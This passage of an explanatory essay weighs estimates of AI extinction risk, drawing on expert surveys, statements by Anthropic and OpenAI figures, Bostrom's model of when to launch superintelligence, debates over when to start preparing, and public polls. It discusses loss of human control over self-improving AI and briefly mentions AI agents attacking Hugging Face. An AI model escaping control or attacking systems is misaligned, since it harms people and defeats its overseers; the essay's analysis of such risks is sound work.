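AI Impacts gave some respondents other versions of the question. One added "within the next 100 years", and the median was still 5%, with a mean of 14.4%. Another covered only extinction or disempowerment that results from people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. If the groups had the same views, this narrower version should have received a lower estimate, because AI can cause the outcome in other ways too. Describing a specific cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

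In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he declined to take part in the survey because many of the questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. This objection doesn't apply to the extinction questions, since a respondent who thought such machines impossible could answer 0%. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part and later regretted it, objects that the general extinction question omits how AI would cause extinction.

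Critics also doubt that the respondents are representative. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face suspects that senior researchers ignore survey invitations, and notes that AI Impacts didn't recruit from conferences on AI ethics. AI Impacts found that researchers with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person it contacted. Their lower response rate probably had little effect on the results, since 59% of these senior respondents gave at least a 5% chance that high-level machine intelligence will turn out extremely badly, compared with 58% of all respondents.

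Staff at AI companies have given higher estimates with nearer dates. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence at the risk of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed publicly and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Fortune (2026). He added that the company doesn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026) also quotes his view that the risk from present models is low. He worries about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement.

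Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board in the same week. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die" (Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026)). He predicts the loss of control only under that condition, and even then he describes the deaths as a possibility. The 59 safety leaders polled in February 2026 gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

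### Why these numbers are weakly grounded

Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of many fires, but there are no records of past superintelligences. Forecasters therefore have to reason from arguments and analogies. They also can't learn from their mistakes, because nobody would be left to correct a forecast that failed to predict extinction. Skill at short-run forecasting is little help either, since it was unrelated to people's views on catastrophe in the 2022 tournament.

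Panels of experts can also disagree enormously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a study of 272 experts from late 2025. They estimated that if AI development continued as usual, 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 85%. LEAP's answers imply only about a 16% chance by 2031, even though an event with just 50 deaths would count. The risks surely overlap, which would lower the 85% figure, but at least one of the panels is probably poorly calibrated.

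People's estimates of the risk can change in a single evening. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience at Harvard University before and after a talk by Soares, who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, and a discussion in which Kestin raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both times, 61% didn't change their estimate, and the mean rose by only six points. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the shift because people chose from broad ranges. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

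Language models' answers aren't an independent check on researchers' estimates. Kauk asked 241 models the AI Impacts question, and their median answer was 10%. Their answers varied much less than researchers' do, probably because the models were trained on the same human writing, including reports of such surveys. In explaining their answers, 18% of the models referred to surveys or experts.

Klainerman considers it irresponsible to predict that AGI will soon kill everyone, because nobody has shown that AI can keep improving itself without human direction. That is a good argument against confident predictions of doom, but it doesn't show that the risk is negligible. Suppose an optimist puts the risk at 0.1% and a pessimist puts it at 10%. A person who thinks each is equally likely to be right should put it at about 5%, which is fifty times the optimist's estimate.

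### The risk in an ordinary year

We can compare these estimates with everyday dangers by converting them into a yearly chance of death. For rapid progress, the LEAP experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 5%. If the risk is the same in each of the 24 years from 2027 to 2050, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.95^(1/24), or 0.21%.

If the catastrophe kills everyone, each person's yearly risk is also 0.21%, or about one in 470. If it kills 10% of people at random, each person's risk is a tenth of that, 0.021%, or one in 4,700. The table compares both cases with rounded American death rates. It also includes Hubinger's estimate, treated as exactly 10% over ten years.

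| Yearly risk of death | Age 30 | Age 70 |
|---|---|---|
| All ordinary causes | About 0.15% | About 2% |
| Road accidents | 0.01–0.02% | 0.01–0.02% |
| AI catastrophe that kills 10% of people, 5% chance by 2050 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| AI catastrophe that kills everyone, 5% chance by 2050 | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| AI kills everyone, 10% chance within ten years | 1% | 1% |

In the milder case, AI is about as dangerous to a person as traffic. In the case where everyone dies, AI is more likely to kill a 30-year-old in a given year than all other causes combined, but it adds only about a tenth to a 70-year-old's existing risk of death. By Hubinger's estimate, AI is about seven times as dangerous as all ordinary causes combined for the 30-year-old, and about half as dangerous as those causes for the 70-year-old.

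LEAP's 5% applies to catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people, so the personal risk lies between the two cases. If one in five such catastrophes killed everyone and the rest killed exactly 10%, the average person would have a 28% chance of dying when one happened. Combined with the 5% chance of a catastrophe, that gives a yearly risk of 0.06%, which is several times the risk from traffic but less than half of a 30-year-old's risk from all ordinary causes. With slow AI progress, the 1% chance by 2050 gives a yearly risk of 0.004% if a tenth of people die.

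AI is also less likely to kill older people, because many of them will die of something else first. If every AI catastrophe kills everyone, a 30-year-old has about a 5% chance of dying in one by 2050, and a 70-year-old has about a 3% chance. The 30-year-old would also lose far more years of life.

The experts' dates imply a fairly steady risk of about 0.25% a year until 2030, 0.21% until 2050 and 0.11% after that. But each forecaster may expect most of the danger to come in the few years around the arrival of superintelligence, without knowing which years those are. The yearly averages would then not show how concentrated the risk is.

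### What a person could gain

The same technology could also save lives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports LEAP's tenth round, from June and July 2026. The median expert expects American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. The forecasts for yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 are 1.65 million with slow progress and 500,000 with rapid progress. With rapid progress, rich countries' economies would grow by 5% a year in 2050, up from 2% recently.

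Forecasters expected gains in health and wealth but only a small rise in average life satisfaction around the world, from 5.44 now to about 5.5 or 5.6 on a ten-point scale by 2040. Many also expected the gains to go mainly to people who are already well off.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a much larger benefit. He asks how high a risk of death people alive today should accept for the chance of a much longer life, counting only their interests. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. He also assumes that superintelligence, if it arrives safely, would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

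Let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Launching it raises the average person's remaining life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below 97.1%. Bostrom also tries a much smaller benefit, in which people gain only 20 years, and allows for a better quality of life. The table gives the highest acceptable risk in each case.

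| Average years left after a safe launch | Life no better than now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

This calculation compares only launching now with never launching. Waiting might be better than both, because researchers could use the time to make AI safer, though some people would die before the launch. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. A year's wait lowers the risk by about two percentage points. In Bostrom's model, about 2.5% of people die during that year, and an immediate launch would have saved 80% of them, or about 2% of everyone. The two effects nearly cancel, and the best wait is eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the same research removes about five points in the first year, and the best wait is 9.4 years. If it starts at 5%, the best choice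 is to launch immediately.

Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can test the finished system. His rough advice is therefore to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

The 97% figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. LEAP's experts expect rapid AI progress to add only ten years to life expectancy compared with slow progress. Adding ten years to the 40 in Bostrom's formula gives a highest acceptable risk of 1 − 40 ÷ 50, or 20%. Even that may be too high, because the ten-year gain is for 2100, when most people alive today will be dead. If they gain five years on average, the limit is 11%. That is just above the 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 that the same panel gave for rapid progress, though some of those catastrophes would leave most people alive.

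The model's death rate also makes an early launch look better. Bostrom converts 40 remaining years into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which is higher than a 70-year-old American's. But most people are young and will die decades from now. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the world's population. With a death rate of 1%, to allow for today's population growing older, the best wait in the 20% example rises from eight months to almost nine years.

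An average also hides the conflict between older and younger people's interests. In that example, the risk of dying during a year's wait takes about 1.6 percentage points off a 70-year-old's chance of reaching a safe launch, but only about 0.12 off a 30-year-old's. The wait makes the launch two percentage points safer for both. Bostrom accepts that old and sick people have reason to want an earlier launch than young and healthy ones. He adds that a grandparent might prefer to wait for a grandchild's sake.

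Many people would refuse such a gamble even if it raised their life expectancy. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. Bostrom allows for this by treating each extra year as worth less than the one before. When he also gives less weight to years in the distant future and assumes life after the launch is twice as good, the best wait in the 20% example is 1.1 years.

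Other omissions are harder to fix with a different number. The calculation counts everyone dying in one day as no worse than the same people dying separately at the same ages, but people care about whether humanity survives them. It also leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent rule by a few people who control the machines, and the question of who should decide, though a patient normally has to consent to surgery.

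The mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom, who is 58, also thinks the race towards superintelligence could kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom addresses part of this criticism in the paper, where he sets aside the interests of future generations and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

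Medicine could also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. About as many people alive today would then die during a 50-year wait for safer AI as would die in less than ten years at present death rates, and most could expect to survive the wait.

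## If it is decades away, is it too early to worry?

A person could accept all these risk estimates and still put off thinking about them, because most of the danger may be decades away. Well-known AI researchers made that argument in 2015 and 2016, when few people in the field expected AGI soon. Their critics mostly agreed that AGI was a long way off, but denied that this justified doing nothing.

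### The case for waiting

Andrew Ng taught AI at Stanford University and built AI systems at Google before he became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. While at Baidu, he said in an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he saw no "realistic path" from the AI he worked on to the kind that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking feared. His 2015 comparison with Mars became much better known. In *Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, he wrote that worrying about evil superintelligence today is like "worrying about overpopulation on the planet Mars", where nobody has even landed. The comparison is persuasive partly because overcrowding happens slowly. Settlers would see it coming for years and would know far more than we do about how to deal with it.

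A panel of 17 experts came to a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), published in September 2016. The panel looked at eight areas, including transport, healthcare and employment, and found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", which also appears in the project's slides, *100 year study on AI presentation* (2016). The finding covers only an "imminent" threat, and the panel was looking 14 years ahead, so it is little help to someone asking about 2045.

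One member of the panel, Oren Etzioni, ran the Allen Institute for AI. In March 2016 he had the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence send a one-question survey to 193 of its fellows, people with long records of achievement in the field. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni considered 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

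### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone in his survey about a threat. Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and he was very worried. Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* Etzioni was criticising, also expected a longer wait than the typical expert. He had asked highly cited AI researchers directly about the danger, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity.

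The answer options also grouped very different views together. A fellow who gave superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving within 25 years would have chosen "more than 25 years", and so would one who gave it no chance before 2200.

Dafoe and Russell's main reply was that if a danger more than 25 years away deserves no attention, people should also have ignored the catastrophic risks of a warming climate. They also warned about expert confidence. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This example shows that a confident "not for a long time" can be wrong, but not how often. Herbert Simon's failed predictions about AI are an equally good example of the opposite mistake.

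In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that people should judge the risk from data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but he didn't address the climate comparison.

In February 2026 Ng still put AGI decades away, defining it as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, such as learning to drive (PYMNTS, *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*). In September he described warnings of extinction from AI as science fiction and as a publicity campaign meant to shape regulation (Constantin 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). Even if companies have selfish reasons for these warnings, the warnings could still be true.

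### When preparation should start

In the article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (October 2019), Russell imagined astronomers finding a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. He argued that governments would start work at once rather than wait until 2068, because they couldn't know in advance how long it would take to find a way to stop it. The right time to worry about a serious problem therefore depends on both when it will arrive and how long a solution will take.

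Russell also thought Ng had chosen the wrong problem on Mars for his analogy. Nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but many companies are spending heavily to make AI more capable. He suggested comparing AI development to a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

In Russell's story, everyone knows when the asteroid will arrive and agrees that the danger is real, because astronomers can calculate its orbit. With AI, both the timing and the danger are disputed. But the argument about preparation time still works without a known date, and people with long timelines have used it. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two writers who expected high-level machine intelligence to arrive later than most AI scientists did still wanted research to begin, because they thought making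 such systems safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination.

If we know that the danger is *T* years away and preparation takes *W* years, work has to start within *T* − *W* years. When these numbers are uncertain, we have to ask how likely the danger is to arrive before the work is finished, and how much of that risk is tolerable.

Suppose the median forecast for AGI is 25 years away, close to the LEAP experts' answer, with a 10% chance that it arrives within 8 years. Suppose also that the necessary research, testing and negotiation will take 15 years. Work that began ten years from now would be finished by the median date. But if AGI arrives in year 8, even work that began today would be only about half done. If the chance that AGI has arrived rises evenly from 10% in year 8 to 50% in year 25, it grows by about 2.4 percentage points a year, which gives the following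 results.

| Work starts | Work ends | Chance that AGI arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Seven years ago | In 8 years | 10% |
| Today | In 15 years | 26% |
| In 5 years | In 20 years | 38% |
| In 10 years | In 25 years | 50% |

Large projects also tend to overrun. A one-in-four chance that the work takes 25 years instead of 15 raises the chance of finishing late, if it starts today, from 26% to 32%. Finishing even one year late could be fatal, while finishing ten years early wastes some money, so uncertainty about how long the work will take or how much time is available is usually a reason to start sooner.

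The same rule can justify waiting. A forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within 30 years and is sure that 15 years of work is enough could wait 15 years to start and still have a 90% chance of being ready. When to start depends more on the chance that AGI arrives early than on the median forecast.

All of this concerns people who can do the work or pay for it. If an asteroid were due in 2069, it would have made sense to fund astronomers and engineers in 2019, but not for everyone else to spend fifty years worrying.

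### Could early work be wasted?

The best argument for waiting is that nobody can make a machine safe without knowing what kind of machine it will be. In the mid-1980s the most successful commercial AI programs were expert systems, which applied hand-written rules. A researcher who spent that decade learning to check those rules for dangerous gaps would have produced little that helps with today's neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data. Researchers who start later can test their ideas on real systems, which is why Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest at the very end.

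Etzioni later suggested a way to tell when it was time to worry. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises his proposal to watch for "canaries", or early warning signs. These included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, AI that formulates its own learning problems, and limited versions of the Turing test, such as puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. He thought that once AI achieved one of these, there would be ample time to design off switches and agree on red lines. He wanted the warning to come well before a machine passed the full Turing test, when he thought it would be too late.

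Some of Etzioni's warning signs have at least partly appeared. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, though only within set areas, and language models handle the pronoun puzzles easily. AI still has trouble deciding which research problems are worth working on. Even so, by Etzioni's own test, it is hard to argue in December 2026 that it is too early to start worrying.

The larger difficulty is the assumption of "ample time", because waiting for a sign works only if preparing takes less time than the gap between the sign and the danger. One such sign came in 2020, when Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix. A superhuman AI researcher will follow seven years after that if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, and full automation will follow twenty years after it if Erdil is right about 2040.

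Some preparation is also useful whatever kind of AI is eventually built. Governments need time to negotiate treaties and train inspectors, and universities need time to train researchers. Dafoe and Russell point out that in 1960, long before neural networks could do anything impressive, the mathematician Norbert Wiener clearly described the problem of machines pursuing badly specified goals. The example also partly supports people who think it is too early to worry, since more than half a century of warning had not produced a solution by the time Dafoe and Russell wrote. But for most of that period very few people were working on one.

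Even work that is partly wasted can be worth doing. In the earlier example of 15 years' work, if anything done in the next ten years is only half as useful as later work because the technology is still unfamiliar, researchers who start today would finish in 20 years instead of 15. If they waited ten years, they would finish in 25. Starting today rather than waiting would lower the chance of being late from 50% to 38%. It would gain nothing if early work were completely useless, so the argument depends on how useful early work would be.

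Etzioni also objected that preparing for a very unlikely disaster because it would be so terrible is a form of Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God, and many philosophers distrust any argument in which a huge stake makes up for a tiny probability. The objection is fair if the chance is one in a billion, but people buy insurance against risks far smaller than 10%. *The basic argument for AI safety*, another post on the same forum, holds that a reasonable person should give superintelligence at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years. A reader replied that superintelligence could arrive in any of many decades, so the chance for each one should start out very small. That is a sensible estimate for someone who knows nothing about the state of AI, but it is much less sensible after seeing the results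 of 2026.

### Does it distract from present harms?

Many critics think worrying about a distant catastrophe is itself harmful. After AI experts signed a statement about extinction in May 2023, an essay in *Noema* argued that the idea of a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators and researchers from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. That year, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The 2024 paper *Big bang, low bar* responds to that editorial. Wharton professor Ethan Mollick made the same complaint in November 2026, as Mills (2026) reported in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*.

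In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom could take part twice. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the same style, that of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact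 would be.

The headlines about extinction made people more worried about it. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, ratings for immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses also rose, by 0.18, when they should have fallen if fears of extinction crowded out other fears. In the third experiment, every group considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

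One result did suggest a distraction effect. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with so many tests some will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. In the larger third experiment, the same measure rose by 0.11, which is indistinguishable from no change. A real effect of 0.42 points would probably have shown up there too.

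So reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about bias or lost jobs, at least straight afterwards. The experiments didn't measure whether it affects the attention of governments and newspapers, which is what Mollick's complaint is about. A person can easily worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearings and a newspaper has one front page. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Emma Hoes puts the conclusion more carefully than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

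### Does the argument need future generations?

People often associate worry about AI with *longtermism*, the view that our effects on the very distant future matter enormously because so many people could live then. In a 2022 essay on longtermism and existential risk, Scott Alexander argued that people who reject longtermism still have reason to worry about AI. If AI killed everyone within the next few decades, the dead would include most of his readers and everyone they know. Alexander thought that longtermists and thoughtful people who care only about the present would rarely disagree in practice. One exception he gave was projects that raise economic growth by a tiny amount that compounds over centuries.

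The strength of this argument depends on the timeline a person accepts. It is convincing for someone who expects superintelligence in the 2030s, and still fairly strong for a 30-year-old who accepts the LEAP forecast. It doesn't apply to someone who is confident that nothing will happen before 2100, who would need to care about future people to have a reason to worry.

Leaving out future people also changes how AI safety compares with other good causes. Suppose that spending $10 billion lowers the chance of everyone dying by one in 10,000, an invented figure. With 8.2 billion people alive, that saves 820,000 lives on average, at about $12,000 each. The best global health charities can save a life for roughly $5,000. If the catastrophe would come in 2064, when about 62% of today's people will still be alive, the cost per life rises to nearly $20,000. A longtermist would also count all the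 generations that extinction would prevent, and would consider the spending far better value than the charities. If the same money lowered the risk by one in 1,000, it would save lives for less than the charities do, even without counting future people. Nobody can measure the effect precisely enough to say which figure is closer to the truth.

If we consider only people alive today, launching AI sooner can even be the better choice, as Bostrom calculated for people who would otherwise die before it could be launched safely. Alexander's point therefore shows that the danger can be personal, but it doesn't settle how much caution people alive today should want.

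### Dangers that need no intelligence explosion

Noah Smith thinks it may be wrong to treat the arrival of AGI or superintelligence as the start of the danger, as nearly everything above does. In November 2026 he wrote that he had become "increasingly skeptical" of safety debates that focus on whether self-improving AI is near.

Smith's greatest fear is an engineered disease. *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026) discusses this threat, which Smith calls "the most pressing and important issue facing our species right now". Natural viruses and bacteria kill people as a side effect of reproducing, but a person with AI's help could design one specifically to kill. Smith takes the recent wave of cyberattacks as evidence that plenty of people would be willing to try. An attack would require only an AI that is good enough at biology and one user with terrible intentions. The AI wouldn't have to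 improve itself or escape anyone's control, so the risk remains even if Naam's arguments against an intelligence explosion are right.

Such an attack would still face obstacles. Turning a design into a living organism takes equipment, materials and laboratory skill, and AI could also help researchers develop vaccines and detect outbreaks sooner. But the general point is consistent with the LEAP experts' forecasts, which include some risk of an AI catastrophe even if AI progresses slowly.

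The preparation-time rule leads to a different conclusion for dangers like these than for superintelligence. The time left to prepare doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, and much of the preparation, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment, is already well understood. It would also help against a natural pandemic, so little of it would be wasted if the AI forecasts were wrong.

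## How worried are people, and what can they reasonably do?

Most Americans worry about AI, and few are enthusiastic about it. Three national polls in September 2026 asked about the speed of AI development. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) gives their wording and samples.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | AI companies should stop (12%), slow down (43%), keep the current pace (37%), speed up (7%) |
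| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | AI companies should stop until their safety can be evaluated (30%), slow down until then (47%), keep the current pace (14%), move faster (5%) |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast (64%), at about the right pace (27%), not fast enough (8%) |

CBS and Quinnipiac offered almost the same choice about a week apart, yet 55% wanted companies to stop or slow down in one poll and 77% in the other. The margins of error, 2.5 and 3.5 points, are too small to explain the gap. The wording probably explains some of it, because Quinnipiac gave a reason for stopping or slowing down ("until their safety can be evaluated") and CBS didn't. The pollsters also recruited people differently. Quinnipiac called random telephone numbers, while YouGov, which ran the CBS poll, uses a panel that people sign up to join.

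Answers also change when people can choose a middle option. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys with random samples. In one, by the Pew Research Center, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% took the middle option. Still, negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. Majorities in both parties, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, said AI was developing too fast in the AP-NORC poll reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

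Americans are unusually negative about AI. In 34 of the 37 countries that Gallup polled, more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned), while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Those who were concerned don't all expect AI to kill them. A person who gives extinction a 2% chance could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" that it "could potentially" happen. The figure is much lower when people are asked whether extinction is likely. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) found that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, in a poll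 of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June.

### Harm to society and harm to oneself

Americans are more likely to expect AI to hurt the job market than to worry about losing their own jobs to it. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities. But only 30% of employed people worried that it would make their own job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier, as TechSpot reports.

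That could be wishful thinking, but the two answers are compatible. If AI eliminated a tenth of all jobs, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would the nine in ten workers who expected to keep theirs.

Many people also worry about AI's effect on their own lives. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. So a person can be very worried about AI without having a view on when it will surpass human intelligence.

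### When the public expects it

In a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 49% expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Participants read short descriptions of both terms before answering. But a 2023 survey with a different sponsor gave similar results. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that the median American expected AGI in two years and superintelligence in five. That forecast put AGI in 2025, when few experts thought it had arrived.

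The public looks much more sceptical on other questions. On the LEAP panel, members of the public expected slower progress on software tasks than the experts did. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) surveyed a random sample of adults in Sweden between June and October 2024 and got 1,026 replies. Only 28.4% thought AI would ever do every type of job as well as people, and those who did tended to expect it to take more than 20 years. Yet 33.9% thought AI would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control, so some people apparently expect such machines but don't expect AI to match people at every job.

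Those answers are consistent, since a machine could be dangerous without being able to cut hair. But the answers vary so much with the question that many people probably had no date in mind before the pollster asked. The public's dates are therefore much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive than the forecasts of people who study it.

### Why only 3% of researchers named extinction

AI researchers can also seem alarmed or calm, depending on the question. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only 3% named existential risk (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). But the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe.

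These results are compatible because an open question with room for one answer identifies only a person's main worry, while a prompted question measures how strong a single worry is on its own. Suppose 100 researchers all give extinction a 5% chance and all think AI is certain to spread misinformation. If they all name misinformation as their main worry, the open question will show no concern about extinction.

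Asking about a specific danger can also exaggerate concern, because people who have never thought about it still have to choose an answer. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and left AI off that list.

The 3% also depends on how the London team sorted the answers. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how Karanam read thousands of them and coded them by hand. Of 3,718 answers, 10.6% were about malicious use, 9.9% about misuse, 8.8% about misinformation and 7.1% about jobs. Existential risk made up 3.4%, but the related worries of alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) were counted separately. Together these four make up at most 10.4%, about the same as the largest category.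 A researcher's fear that terrorists would use AI to design a virus might have been counted under malicious use.

Even by the broader figure, about nine in ten researchers were thinking mainly of something else. But they answered before October 2025, so their answers can't reflect the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face or METR's findings at Anthropic.

Familiarity with the arguments may matter too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about a catastrophe. Learning about the danger may make people worry, or people who find it implausible may not bother to read about it. Selection can produce large differences. Kestin and Soares point out that even before the talk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate was about ten times the AI researchers'.

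### From concern to anxiety

Expressing concern in a poll is different from having anxiety. Doctors screen for anxiety with questions such as how often in the past two weeks a person has been unable to stop worrying, while most pollsters only ask what people think.

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* comes a little closer because it reports people's feelings about AI. About half of Americans were worried, and the share who felt angry had risen from 19% to 30% by August 2026. Using AI doesn't seem to reduce worry much, since 48% of daily users were worried too, though some of them may use it only because their employer expects it.

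These figures don't measure how worry about AI affects people's sleep, work or health. Even a survey linking fear of AI to poor sleep couldn't show that the fear was the cause, because anxious people tend to worry about many things. Experiments avoid that problem, but the ones on extinction headlines measured opinions straight after reading, so they provide little evidence about distress months later. Someone who has lost sleep over AI for weeks has a good reason to see a doctor, whichever forecast turns out to be right.

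### Do people act as if they expect it?

People's financial decisions might show their beliefs better than polls do. In early 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed a test based on real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation.

Suppose people expect AI to make them much richer in twenty years. They have less reason to save now, and some will want to borrow against their future wealth. If they expect AI to kill them instead, they also have less reason to save. In either case lenders become scarcer and borrowers more eager, so long-term real rates should rise. A simplified version of a standard formula shows by how much:

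real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance that everyone dies + (γ × yearly growth in spending per person)

Here γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. If impatience is 1%, growth is 2% and γ is 1, the real rate is 3%. Growth of 10% a year would raise it to 11%. If growth stayed at 2% but everyone had a 5% chance of dying each year, the rate would be 8%.

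Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when the economists wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish developed the idea into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

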